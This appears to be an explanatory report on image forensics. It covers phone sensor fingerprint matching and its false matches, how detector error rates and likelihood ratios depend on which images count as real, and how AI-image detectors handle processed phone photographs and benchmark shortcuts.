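Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río (2025), in *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, explained the contradictory results for the Galaxy S9. Samsung sells its Galaxy S phones with one chip in the United States and another in most other markets. Iuliani and colleagues had tested only the US version, while Albisani and colleagues had used the global one. The global S9, S9+, S10 and S10+ all leave the same pattern in pictures taken in the default photo mode, but the US versions do not. A US Galaxy S10 can still falsely match other US phones, but the 2025 study did not investigate why.

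The pattern shows up when software compares a fingerprint with shifted copies of itself. A true sensor fingerprint resembles itself only at zero shift. The Samsung fingerprints also resemble themselves at regular diagonal shifts, for example at multiples of 60 pixels in one direction and 65 in the other. This suggests the phone processes pictures in blocks, although the exact source is unknown. The standard clean-up, which subtracts row and column averages, presumably misses most of the pattern because a diagonal pattern largely averages out along each row and column. The wide and telephoto cameras inside one S10 share the pattern even though they have separate sensors.

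The researchers found no such pattern in the Galaxy S20 to S24, except for traces in the S21+ that were strong enough to push five photographs over the threshold. The pattern remains in Samsung's cheaper phones, including the A56, which went on sale in 2025. The A53 has its own pattern, while the A54, A55 and A56 share one. Most photographs from these phones scored above 10,000 against a fingerprint from the same model, whether or not the fingerprint came from the phone that took the photograph.

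On the affected S phones, the problem can be avoided by building the fingerprint from raw images, which PRO mode can save without the processing that adds the pattern. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues did this for a Galaxy S10 and compared the fingerprint with ordinary photographs. At a threshold of 60, it identified 94 percent of the photographs from that camera, with no false matches. The photographs still contained the diagonal pattern, but the fingerprint did not, so the pattern could not contribute to a match.

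Most of the remaining misses involved HDR photographs, which the phone merges from several frames. The phone aligns the frames piece by piece, which shifts the sensor's fingerprint differently across the picture. In one picture, the best alignment was 5 pixels down and 3 across in the top left corner, but 5 down and −3 across in the bottom left. A test that tries one alignment for the whole picture therefore finds only part of the fingerprint. The diagonal pattern moves in the same way and is easier to detect, so it could help locate the shifts, but the researchers had not yet built a tool to do this.

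Raw capture requires access to the phone, which an investigator with only online photographs does not have, and the A-series phones in the study cannot save raw images at all. In these cases, software would have to remove the pattern from ordinary photographs and keep the weaker sensor signal. *Beyond Non-Unique Artifacts* (2026), by David Vázquez-Padín and Fernando Pérez-González, proposes a way to do this for Samsung phones using singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into layers, from strongest to weakest. A strong pattern that recurs across many pictures can end up in the strongest layers, apart from the weaker signal.

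### A pattern from editing software

The artifact can also come from editing software. Jan Butora and Patrick Bas showed in 2024 that many of the false matches between standalone cameras came from Adobe's software, which adds its own pattern when it turns a raw file into a finished picture. Pictures from two different cameras can therefore have matching noise because both were processed with the same program. Butora and Bas modelled the pattern, which greatly reduced the number of false matches, and later developed a test that finds it in areas as small as 128 by 128 pixels.

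The Adobe finding also shows how hard it is to assemble a clean set of reference photographs. Iuliani and colleagues had checked every file's metadata for editing software, but that check cannot detect editing if the software tag is missing or altered. False matches can also have more mundane causes. Loison and colleagues mention research on a visible watermark that appears on some photographs from Xiaomi's Mi 9 and is the same from phone to phone.

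### Subtracting the score of similar phones

Finding and removing one artifact at a time is slow work, and a software update can undo it. In October 2026, Loison and colleagues proposed a correction that does not require knowing what the artifact looks like. They compare a photograph with the suspected phone and with other phones of the same model and software version. Since all of these phones share the artifact, their average score shows how much of the suspect's score the artifact could explain. The corrected score is

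ΔsPCE = sPCE(photo, suspect) − (1/K) · Σ_i sPCE(photo, phone i)

The sPCE is the signed version of the PCE, and the sum runs over the *K* other phones. The idea comes from speaker recognition, where software adjusts a voice recording's score by comparing the recording with a background group of other speakers.

Suppose there are four phones of the same model, A to D. Phone A took the first photograph and phone B took the second, which contains less of the artifact. The scores might be:

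| | Phone A | Phone B | Phone C | Phone D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph, usual score | 900 | 700 | 650 | 750 |
| First photograph, corrected score | 200 | −67 | −133 | 0 |
| Second photograph, usual score | 100 | 300 | 110 | 90 |
| Second photograph, corrected score | −67 | 200 | −53 | −80 |

For phone A and the first photograph, the average of the other three scores is 700, so the corrected score is 900 − 700 = 200. No fixed threshold works for the uncorrected scores, because one low enough to accept phone B for the second photograph would also accept all four phones for the first. With the corrected scores, a threshold of 100 picks the right phone for both photographs.

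Loison and colleagues tested the correction on 30 phones, ten each from Apple, Google and Samsung. From 37,765 photographs, they kept 1,200, or 40 per phone, all taken without digital zoom and with the most common metadata for that model and software version. They used 20 photographs per phone to build the fingerprint and 20 for testing. They divided the phones into eight groups by model and software version and compared photographs only with phones in the same group. This is the hardest case, because only the sensor distinguishes the phones. There were 600 comparisons with the right phone and 1,920 with a wrong one.

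For each group, they set the threshold so that 5 percent of the wrong phones would match, and then counted how many photographs matched the right phone:

| Group | Phones | Usual score: right matches (threshold) | Corrected score: right matches (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 10 Pro XL | 4 | 52.5% (2,051) | 77.5% (483) |
| Pixel 10 Pro | 6 | 50.8% (2,652) | 60.0% (908) |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, first software version | 5 | 30.0% (1,117) | 44.0% (440) |
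| Galaxy S25 Ultra, second software version | 3 | 51.7% (1,802) | 63.3% (828) |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, third software version | 2 | 47.5% (719) | 70.0% (68) |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.2 | 4 | 13.8% (314) | 90.0% (30) |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 4 | 11.2% (1,527) | 93.8% (59) |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.0.1 | 2 | 32.5% (213) | 77.5% (9) |

A threshold of 60 is now far too low for the usual score. Keeping false matches down to one in 20 required thresholds between 213 and 2,652, which rejected about half or more of the correct matches. On the iPhone 17 Pro Max with iOS 26.1, the usual score matched 11.2 percent of the photographs to the right phone, while the corrected score matched 93.8 percent. The gain was much smaller for Google and Samsung phones, and on one version of the Galaxy S25 Ultra the corrected score still missed more than half of the photographs.

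These figures do not yet justify use in casework. A false match rate of 5 percent is more than two thousand times the rate in the 2009 test. The researchers could not measure lower rates reliably because the smallest groups contained only 40 comparisons with a wrong phone, so a 5 percent rate meant just two false matches. They also set the thresholds on the same photographs they used to measure success, which tends to make a method look better than it is. No group had more than six phones. In the two-phone groups, the corrected score is just one phone's score minus the other's, so it can only show which of the two fits better.

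The correction also assumes that the phone that took the photograph is among the candidates. In the example, phone A's high score raises the average that the software subtracts from the other three phones' scores, which lowers their corrected scores. If phone A were missing, phone D's corrected score for the first photograph would rise from 0 to 750 − 675 = 75. In a real case, the phone that took the picture may not be among the candidates, and the test would then be more likely to point to an innocent owner. Loison and colleagues suggest using a fixed set of phones known not to be the suspect's, but they have not tested this.

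On the Pixel phones, scores for correct matches fell into two separate ranges, and all the exceptionally high scores came from landscape photographs, although every reference picture was upright. The researchers could not explain this, so some of the signal that separates one Pixel from another may have an unidentified cause.

### Is the fingerprint gone or only masked?

The evidence suggests that phone software masks the sensor fingerprint in ordinary photographs rather than erasing it. The clearest demonstration is the raw-capture test on the Galaxy S10, in which a clean fingerprint identified 94 percent of ordinary photographs. It would have matched none of them if Samsung's processing had erased the sensor's flaws. That test covered only one phone model, from 2019. Loison and colleagues extend the conclusion to phones from 2025, most convincingly for the iPhone 17 Pro Max. For Google's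 and Samsung's latest phones, their data cannot show whether the remaining misses come from a weaker fingerprint or from a correction that removes too little of the artifact.

Some processing does destroy the fingerprint. Little of it survives in the blurred background of a portrait. Masking Apple's pattern there keeps the damaged area out of the calculation but doesn't restore the fingerprint, so few useful pixels remain if most of the frame is blurred. Merging frames keeps the fingerprint but moves parts of it, and software can recover it if it can work out the shifts. Loison and colleagues left out digital zoom, and they list night, portrait and zoom modes as open questions. None of these studies tested a generative zoom like that of the Pixel 10 Pro. The detail that such a zoom adds should contain no fingerprint to recover.

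A high score is therefore weaker evidence than it was in 2009. For an affected phone, a PCE of several thousand may show only that the photograph came from some phone with the same software. To link it to one phone, an examiner needs either raw reference images or a set of other phones of the same model and software version for comparison. Matching the make and model alone is not enough, because the two versions of the Galaxy S9 leave different patterns and an iPhone's pattern can change with an update.

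## What does an error rate mean when the "real" examples are mixed?

The false match rates for sensor fingerprints depended heavily on which non-matching phones the researchers chose, and for some models they rose sharply when Iuliani and colleagues compared only phones of the same model. Error rates for detectors that judge an image or a text by its content also depend on the tester's choices. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a report on provenance and detection methods, gives the usual definition of a false positive, "labeling authentic content as synthetic or manipulated". To count false positives, a tester must first sort the test items into authentic and synthetic, and a photograph with a generative step could be counted as either.

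### One detector, several error rates

A false positive rate is a weighted average. Suppose the real items in a test are of several kinds. If kind *k* makes up a share *w_k* of the real items, and the detector flags a fraction *f_k* of that kind, the false positive rate (FPR) is

FPR = Σ_k w_k · f_k

The numbers in the following example are invented. Someone runs a detector on 10,000 images:

| Kind of image | Images | Flagged as AI-made | Share flagged |
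|---|---|---|---|
| Fully generated | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Lightly processed photograph | 6,300 | 63 | 1% |
| Heavily enhanced photograph | 2,250 | 135 | 6% |
| Photograph with generative zoom | 450 | 270 | 60% |

If the zoom photographs count as real, there are 9,000 real images, of which 70 percent are lightly processed, 25 percent heavily enhanced and 5 percent zoomed. The false positive rate is 0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 6% + 0.05 × 60% = 5.2%. Zoom photographs make up only 5 percent of the real images but more than half of the false positives. Of the 1,418 images the detector flagged, 950, or 67 percent, were AI-made.

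If the zoom photographs count as AI-made, 8,550 real images remain. The detector flagged 198 of them, so the false positive rate is 2.3 percent. The detector's flags are the same as before, but the 270 zoom photographs among them now count as correct, so 1,220 of the 1,418 flags are right, or 86 percent. The detector also missed 180 zoom photographs that now count as AI-made, so its detection rate, the share of AI-made images it flags, falls from 95 to 84 percent.

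A tester can also leave the zoom photographs out, perhaps because the test collection is too old to include any. This combines the better false positive rate with the better detection rate:

| Zoom photographs | False positive rate | Detection rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as real | 5.2% | 95% | 67% |
| Count as AI-made | 2.3% | 84% | 86% |
| Left out | 2.3% | 95% | 83% |

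The error rate also changes over time as the mix of real images changes. Suppose that new phones raise the share of zoom photographs from 5 to 15 percent of real images, at the expense of lightly processed ones. With the first definition, the false positive rate becomes 0.6% + 1.5% + 9.0% = 11.1%, more than double the old figure. A published rate is therefore hard to use without the definition of "real", the mix of real items and the date. Separate rates for each kind of real item are more useful, because readers can weight them to match their own mix. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) gives separate false positive rates for different web page contexts.

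Medical researchers call this variation the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed on patients with a high rate of disease will typically miss a larger share of cases, and raise false alarms less often, in a population where the disease is rarer. The textbook definition of a test's sensitivity is the proportion of people with the disease who test positive. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* argues that this definition is incomplete until someone specifies which people, since sensitivity may differ between a population with severe cases and one with mild cases.

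### How a definition gets into a detector

Researchers rarely agree on which images count as "real". In *LAION-Mobile*, a collection of nearly a million smartphone photographs from the web, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) call an image real if a camera captured it from a physical scene, whatever processing the phone applied, and fake only if a generative model synthesised its content. A night-mode photograph is therefore real. A 100x zoom photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro meets both definitions, because a camera captured the scene and a diffusion model synthesised part of the content. This conflict hardly affects their results, because only 212 of the 675,816 photographs with a known phone release date came from phones released in 2021 or later.

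Other projects define "real" differently. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose AI models with a prompt that counts enhancement as AI-made but not cropping or compression alone. In *IVT-Guard* (2026), a prompt used to prepare descriptions of real images covers anything a camera captured or a human artist created, including paintings. *MIRAGE* (2025) told annotators to label an image "AI-generated" if it had obvious flaws or felt AI-generated, and gave "excessively smooth skin" as an example. Annotators could choose "Uncertain", but they could easily mislabel a portrait that a phone had smoothed.

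Training a detector on such labels builds their definition of "real" into it, often without anyone having chosen that definition deliberately. Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, traced the real images in 15 datasets and benchmarks for detecting generated images. Eight used ImageNet, which dates from 2009, and seven used LSUN, from 2015. In practice, "real" in these collections means a photograph from before generative phone cameras. The definition depends even more on old photographs in *DRIFT* (2026), which trains a detector on real images alone, from three collections that include LSUN. The detector therefore classifies images by how closely they resemble those photographs.

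Training data can greatly change a detector's results. *SSAFE* (2026) compared detectors trained on four datasets, using a test that included photographs from recent smartphones. One detector correctly identified 98.3 percent of the real photographs as real, and another only 29.7 percent. The datasets also differed in size and in the AI-made images they contained, so the definition of "real" cannot explain the whole gap.

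Developers also choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an item. Von Stryk and Keuper set each detector's threshold on a separate labelled collection, at the point where its two kinds of error were equally common. A detector called UnivFD flagged 0.2 percent of the smartphone photographs with a threshold from older generated images, and 39.1 percent of the same photographs with one from a 2026 collection.

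Text detectors pose the same problem, particularly when they have a label for mixed authorship. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed, so any essay flagged as AI was a false positive. GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" results as AI use and also accepted less confident results. Old essays are a reliable sample of human writing, but they include none of the chatbot-polished human writing that teachers and admissions officers now have to judge.

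### Why most flags can be wrong

The share of flags that are right also depends on the base rate, π, which is the share of AI-made items among everything the detector checks. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the formula, in which TPR is the detection rate:

Share of flags that are right = π·TPR / [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR]

If 1 percent of images are AI-made, and a detector flags 90 percent of those and 1 percent of real images, about 48 percent of its flags will be right. Among 10,000 images, it would flag 90 of the 100 AI-made ones and 99 of the 9,900 real ones. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives a similar example for essays, with a detector that flags 95 percent of AI-written essays and 5 percent of human ones. Only about 16 percent of its flags are right if 1 percent of the essays are AI-written, compared with 95 percent if half are.

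Yu and colleagues collected 600 AI-made images and 638 photographs, but these numbers reflect how they built the benchmark and don't measure how common AI-made images are online. The base rate also depends on the definition of "real". In the invented example, 10 percent of the images are AI-made if zoom photographs count as real, and 14.5 percent if they do not. Changing the definition therefore changes all three quantities in the formula.

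### The likelihood ratio

Forensic statisticians separate the strength of a finding from the base rate by using a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the finding is under two hypotheses:

LR = P(finding, if the first hypothesis is true) / P(finding, if the second is true)

A ratio of 10 means that the finding is ten times more probable under the first hypothesis. It does not mean that the first hypothesis is ten times more likely to be true, because that also depends on the odds before the finding. Bayes' theorem connects them:

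odds before the finding × LR = odds after the finding

In the invented example, with zoom photographs counted as real, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.052, or about 18. Before the flag, the odds that an image is AI-made are 1,000 to 9,000, or 1 to 9. Multiplying by 18 gives odds of about 2 to 1, which is the 67 percent probability from before.

That ratio treats the doubtful image as a random draw from the whole mix, but an examiner often knows what kind of photograph it would be if it were not fully generated. If the alternative is a lightly processed photograph, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. If the alternative is a photograph taken with generative zoom, as for a picture of a distant airliner, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.60 = 1.6. A flag would then raise the probability that the picture is fully generated from 10 percent to only about 15 percent.

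Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, give a general formula for the bottom half of the ratio when there are many possible alternatives, *H_j*:

P(finding, if the second hypothesis is true) = Σ_j w_j · P(finding, if H_j is true)

This is the same weighted average as the false positive rate. Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argue that the weights are personal to the juror or other decision maker and unknown to the expert, so nobody should simply adopt an expert's ratio. They recommend that experts show the range of ratios that reasonable assumptions produce. For the flagged image, that range could run from 1.6 to 95, which is less impressive than a single figure of 18 but shows how much the ratio depends on the assumptions.

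Lund and Iyer also point out that any alternative left off the list gets a weight of zero, and suspect that people do this by accident or for convenience more often than because they believe the alternative is impossible. Leaving zoom photographs out of a test collection gives them a weight of zero too. The ratio is then 0.95 / 0.023 = 41, higher than the 18 or 36 that result from counting the zoom photographs as real or as AI-made. Fenton, Jamieson and colleagues (2020) describe the same danger in DNA cases, where even a high ratio may fail to support the prosecution's hypothesis if the defence hypothesis does not cover every other possibility. Similarly, a ratio of 41 in favour of "fully generated" over "ordinary photograph" is little help if the image is probably a zoom photograph.

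Someone could get the same figure of 41 by taking the detection rate from a test that counted zoom photographs as real and the false positive rate from one that counted them as AI-made. Brümmer and de Villiers (2014), in *What is the 'relevant population' in Bayesian forensic inference?*, warn against mixing definitions in this way. The background assumptions must be the same for both hypotheses.

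### Choosing the relevant population

The alternatives and their weights make up what forensic scientists call the relevant population. *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the group that the unknown speaker would have come from if the suspect were not the speaker. That group can be very large, small or even just one other person. For a doubtful image, the equivalent is the set of photographs it would have come from if no generator had made it.

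One answer is to use the mix of examples that people send to an examiner. Morrison, Ochoa and Thiruvaran (2012), in *Database selection for forensic voice comparison*, argue that investigators submit two recordings only if the voices sound alike, so the population should be speakers similar enough for an investigator to have submitted them. People likewise tend to check images that look odd. Suppose that they submit one in a hundred of the lightly processed photographs in the invented example, one in ten of the heavily enhanced ones and half of the zoomed ones. If the detector's false positive rate for each kind stayed the same, it would flag about 149 of the 513 real photographs submitted. That is a false positive rate of 29 percent, compared with 5.2 percent across all the real photographs.

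Forensic scientists disagree about how far an examiner may use the evidence itself to narrow the population. *Questions, propositions and assessing different levels of evidence* (Hughes and Rhodes, 2018) describes the dispute. Tacha Hicks and colleagues hold that experts should not define the hypotheses using findings that need expert interpretation. If an examiner compares a shoe print only with prints from other Nike Air Max shoes, the result leaves out the value of having narrowed the print down to that model. Geoffrey Morrison and colleagues reply that a reference sample that poorly matches the questioned recording, for example in the speaker's sex or language, inflates the likelihood ratio.

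Both concerns apply to the airliner. If the examiner compares it with photographs in general, the flag's ratio of 18 is far too high. If the examiner compares it only with zoom photographs because of its painted-looking texture, the ratio of 1.6 leaves out the evidence from the texture. Suppose that all zoom photographs have this texture, no other photographs do, and 10 percent of generated images do. Since zoom photographs are 5 percent of real photographs, the texture has a ratio of 0.10 / 0.05 = 2. Multiplying by 1.6 gives about 3.2 for the texture and the flag together. Hughes and Rhodes favour this type of approach, in which the expert assesses both the group-level and the individual evidence and reports one combined conclusion.

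DNA analysts face a similar choice between databases. *Choice of population database for forensic DNA profile analysis* (Steele and Balding, 2014) notes that the number of possible human populations is essentially unlimited. Analysts often calculate a result with each available database and report the one most favourable to the defence. Steele and Balding would instead use only the database that best matches the ancestry of the person in question. For a photograph, the closest equivalent would be a collection from the phone model, software version and shooting mode the photographer claims to have used. But *Forensic identification* (2012) explains that the opposing sides may each have a reasonable case for a different population, because one focuses on the suspect and the other on everyone else who could have left the trace.

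The experts cannot always wait for the two sides to settle this. Hughes and Rhodes report that the defence supplies a well-formed alternative in fewer than 5 percent of their criminal cases, so they usually have to formulate it themselves. The British government's DNA guidance, *Allele frequency databases and reporting guidance*, requires a report to name the population and justify choosing it whenever the choice affects the ratio. Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues recommend that voice examiners also describe their test data and tell the court that deciding whether the data are good enough is a subjective judgment. If examiners cannot get test data that resemble the case closely enough, they should stop the evaluation. For photographs, this would mean giving no likelihood ratio for a picture from a new zoom mode until someone has tested the detector on photographs from that mode.

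## Can a test tell a processed photograph from a generated image?

A fully generated image should not match any camera's fingerprint, because no camera sensor produced it. Klier and Baier (2026), in *Boon or Bane*, used the standard matching software to compare 51 images from ChatGPT 5 and 99 from Adobe's Firefly Image 4, most of them photorealistic, with the fingerprints of 22 phones. At the usual PCE threshold of 60, every ChatGPT image matched every phone, and the false match rate for Firefly was 61 percent. They warn that someone could generate illegal pictures that an examiner would wrongly trace to an innocent person's phone.

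### Why generated images match phones

Shared artifacts cause the false matches between real phones, but they do not seem to explain these results, because the Huawei, Samsung and Apple phones that had falsely matched each other in earlier tests scored no higher than the rest. Klier and Baier instead blame an anomaly in the corner of the generated images, whose cause they do not know. When they cropped all the images and fingerprints to the central 512 by 512 pixels, no generated image scored above 60 against any phone.

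Cropping can hide a true match because it keeps only about 2 percent of a 12-megapixel photograph. A match that scores 1,700 at full size would score less than 40 after the crop, too low to count. Klier and Baier showed that generated images still matched their own generators after cropping, but they did not compare phone photographs with the phones that took them. A smaller picture also leaves the software fewer shifts to search, which lowers chance peaks. The median score of phone photographs against the Firefly fingerprint fell from 34 to 22, so the smaller search may account for part of the improvement.

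The sample was also small. There were no false matches among 150 generated images, but the true false-match rate could still be as high as 2 percent. The rate in the 2009 Flickr test was one in 42,000. The phone photographs came from the 2021 collection by Albisani and colleagues, so the experiment did not cover the processing in current phones.

Generated images have a fingerprint even though no sensor made them. The fingerprint formula averages out whatever differs between pictures and keeps whatever recurs, whether it comes from a sensor or from software. One network with fixed weights makes all of a generator's images, and it leaves a faint repeating pattern in them. Klier and Baier needed only three images of each size to estimate this pattern. When they compared other images of the same size from the same generator with it, the median score was about 60,600 for Firefly and 549,000 for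 ChatGPT. Images of a different size scored about as low as unrelated pictures, because a generator makes them by starting from a different grid, not by cropping a finished picture.

Generators also reproduce the grain of the photographs in their training data. Klier and Baier found that darker areas were noisier in both generated images and phone photographs, with a correlation of about −0.5 between noise and brightness. This mostly reflects ordinary grain, which a phone's tone mapping amplifies in the shadows. A sensor fingerprint grows stronger with more light, so the result does not show that generators imitate a sensor's flaws.

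### The traces that detectors use

Most AI-image detectors pick up whatever separates the real images in their training data from the generated ones, rather than comparing a picture with a particular device. Three kinds of trace are especially useful.

Many generators work on a small grid of numbers, which a network called a decoder enlarges into a full picture, often by a factor of eight in each direction. This enlargement, called upsampling, leaves regular patterns in the fine detail, which a detector can find by separating the picture into coarse and fine frequencies.

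Demosaicing leaves a trace in real photographs, a relationship between neighbouring colour values that follows the pattern of the sensor's colour filters. A generator has no colour filters, so its images lack this trace unless the generator has copied it from training photographs.

Generated images also tend to have too little random noise. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, explain why, using the autoencoder, a pair of networks found in many generators. An encoder compresses a photograph *x* into a short code *z*, and a decoder rebuilds the photograph from the code. With a squared-error objective the best output is again an average, here of all photographs that share the code, E[x | z]. The variance of photographs then splits into two parts:

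Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

A picture rebuilt by an autoencoder keeps the variation recorded in the autoencoder's compressed code and loses the rest, including most random sensor noise. Actual autoencoders also use perceptual training objectives, but researchers found that they still lose noise.

A model inside a camera can leave similar traces. A noise-reduction network also returns something close to an average and removes sensor noise. A trained demosaicing step may not follow the classical formulas, and a generative zoom enlarges a small input much as a decoder does. Masud and colleagues note that many of the networks in camera software share their training objectives with generative image editors. A photograph of a real aircraft could therefore lack the traces a detector uses to identify camera images and contain some that it uses to identify generated ones.

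### Passing a real photograph through a model

Nebioglu and colleagues measured this effect by separating two things that AI editing does to a photograph. Inpainting fills a marked area with new content, as Apple's Clean Up does. Many inpainting models first pass the whole picture through an autoencoder, which slightly changes every pixel, including those outside the marked area. The researchers made versions with and without each change and ran a detector of diffusion images on them:

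| Picture | Contains generated content | Background passed through the autoencoder | Flagged as AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | No | No | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder only | No | Yes | 91% |
| Photograph with an inpainted area | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Inpainted photograph with the original content put back in that area | No | Yes | 88% |

The detector reacted to the autoencoder rather than to the new content. In the second row, the scene is unchanged and a viewer would hardly notice a difference, but the detector flagged 91 percent of the pictures. Given only the unedited background, it was right about 95 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for the whole picture. The benchmark contains 30,000 sets of matched images, and half of the edits cover less than about 4 percent of the picture.

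Some editing programs change only the marked area of a photograph. Detectors, including two commercial services, did much worse on these pictures, although the generated content was the same. People also found edits hard to spot. In one study, 153 participants correctly identified 72 percent of real photographs and 64 percent of ordinary inpainted ones.

As a result, a detector may flag a faithful phone photograph because the phone ran the whole frame through a neural network, and pass one from which somebody has removed a person. A flag is then evidence that software processed the picture, but the examiner still has to determine whether the processing changed anything that matters.

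Autoencoder traces can nevertheless be very specific. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, passed images through an autoencoder and measured how much they changed. An image that came from the same decoder changes very little, while a camera photograph usually changes more. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of real photographs, the test caught 94 to 100 percent of images from four versions of the generator Stable Diffusion when it used the exact decoder, but only 7 to 42 percent when it used a near-identical version. If a phone maker used such a decoder for zoom and published it, an examiner could perhaps test whether a photograph had gone through that phone's zoom, which would be more useful than a general verdict of "AI-made".

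The trace does not survive further processing well, though. Pandey also trained detectors on real photographs and autoencoder copies of them. Resizing an image once and resaving it as a JPEG, or blurring it mildly, lowered their detection rate by 19 to 27 percentage points. Blur also causes false positives in some tests. AEROBLADE, which measures how closely an autoencoder can reproduce a picture, flagged 48 percent of slightly degraded real photographs as generated. A blurred photograph has little fine detail to lose, so the autoencoder reproduces it well, as it does a generated image. Phone noise reduction also removes fine detail and might have the same effect, but Pandey did not test it.

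Training a detector on degraded real photographs can prevent many of these false positives. One of Pandey's detectors flagged 39.9 percent of degraded real photographs when its training set contained only originals and autoencoder copies. After Pandey added blurred photographs labelled as real, the rate fell to 4 percent, but the detector also caught fewer generated images.

### Detectors on ordinary phone photographs

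Results on photographs straight from phones are less clear. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper ran eleven published detectors and their own variant of one of them on 9,115 phone photographs (738 for one slow detector). With thresholds set on a 2026 collection of real and generated images, the detectors flagged between 17 and 91 percent of the phone photographs as generated. The detector that flagged 17 percent did worse than guessing at telling real from generated images in the 2026 collection. Several detectors also wrongly flagged most photographs in three laboratory collections, so the way the researchers gathered their web photographs does not fully explain the errors.

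If neural processing in phones caused these errors, phones that use more of it should produce more errors. The researchers used manufacturers' descriptions to classify phone models, then compared models with heavy neural processing to models with none. Two detectors flagged more photographs from the heavily processed group, four flagged fewer and six showed no clear difference. One detector's false positive rate was 49 percentage points lower for the heavily processed group. The researchers suggest that newer phones remove noise that some detectors mistake for a sign of generation. But all the phones in the heavily processed group came out between 2018 and 2020, when the software mostly merged frames and reduced noise, so the comparison cannot show how detectors respond to photographs taken with a generative zoom.

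Keuper and Keuper tested newer phones, but with only a few dozen photographs from an iPhone 13 mini and an iPhone 15 Pro. One of the six detectors classified every iPhone photograph in a sample from the web as real, but none of those from the 15 Pro. The researchers also photographed identical scenes with the 13 mini in good and poor light, because phones do more merging and enhancement in poor light. One detector's accuracy fell from 100 percent in good light to 50 percent in poor light. They present this result as evidence that enhancement confuses detectors, but their table shows that two detectors did better in poor light and three did equally well in both.

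The test files were raw photographs, whereas the collections commonly used for training contain only JPEGs. File format may therefore explain some of the failures on the newer phones, but not the difference in results between good and poor light, because the files from both were raw.

These experiments show that detectors often flag real phone photographs, and that passing a photograph through an autoencoder can cause a detector to flag it. None of them used photographs from a phone with a diffusion-based zoom, so they don't measure how often detectors would flag a Pixel owner's zoomed picture of an aircraft.

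### How benchmarks choose their real images

A benchmark's choice of real images affects the false positive rate and can also give detectors a shortcut. In GenImage, a widely used benchmark, the real images are JPEG files and the generated ones are PNG files, which store pictures without loss. A detector can therefore score well by picking up traces of JPEG compression. The generated images also come in only a few sizes, so size is another clue.

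Chameleon, a newer benchmark built from images found on the web, allows an even simpler shortcut. Pandey found that all 14,863 real images are exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated images is. A program that called every image of that width real and the rest generated would make one mistake in 26,033 images. Resizing every image before analysis removes the original width, but it can leave traces that reveal it.

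Matching the sizes does not fully solve the problem, because the method used can change which detector appears better. Synthbuster, another benchmark, pairs generated images with camera photographs that are mostly over 4,000 pixels wide. Pandey matched the sizes in two ways. When he shrank the photographs, his detector caught 4.4 percentage points more generated images than a competitor trained on 162,000 generated images. When he cropped them instead, it caught 9.7 points fewer. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels and removes noise, while cropping keeps the noise but shows only a small part of the scene.

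Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, tried to remove such shortcuts from a dataset of 1.43 million real and generated images. They filtered 13 million candidate images from web collections down to 2.9 million, removing duplicates, small pictures, images with watermarks, collages, very cluttered scenes and pictures dominated by text. They also removed pictures that scored poorly on automatic measures of quality and attractiveness. An AI model then described each remaining picture, and generators made new images from those descriptions, so that the real and generated images would show similar things. A second round of filtering applied the same limits to both groups.

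This makes the comparison fairer, but the "real" images are now good-looking web pictures that passed the filters. The web collections come from papers published in 2021 and 2023, before phones with a diffusion-based zoom went on sale. The filters also remove some of the pictures that people would want to check, such as dark, blurry photographs of accidents or photographs of documents. A false positive rate from such a benchmark is weak evidence of how often a test would wrongly flag those pictures.

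Gushchin and colleagues then processed each test image with up to five of 35 methods, including blur, repeated compression and colour changes. They report results as ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen generated image higher than a randomly chosen real one, where guessing gives 0.5. On the hardest processed images, the best existing specialised detector reached 0.550, and the best detector trained on the team's own data reached 0.752.

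Much of the loss came from false positives on real images. Neural compression, which stores a picture as a code and rebuilds it with a trained decoder, mainly increased these errors in conventional detectors. That fits the autoencoder experiment by Nebioglu and colleagues, since a photograph compressed this way has also passed through an encoder and decoder. If phones or websites adopt neural compression to save space, ordinary photographs could also be mistaken for generated images.

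### Marking the generated parts

Software can try to show which parts of a picture a model generated, instead of giving one verdict on the whole. This would suit a photograph in which somebody has replaced an overhead wire with sky. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how social media might credit AI-made content, tested a detector on 100 real and 100 fully generated images, and on 100 photographs paired with AI-edited versions. The detector did better on the fully generated images, and its single score could not show where an edit was.

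Current methods locate edits only roughly. Nebioglu and colleagues trained several networks to mark inpainted areas and scored them by intersection over union:

IoU = area that is both marked and edited / area that is marked, edited or both

A perfect answer scores 1. The two networks with the most detailed results averaged between 0.37 and 0.49. A network would score 0.5 if it marked an area of the right size but put a third of it in the wrong place. That may be accurate enough to direct an examiner to the right part of a picture, but not to decide whether one letter on a licence plate is genuine.

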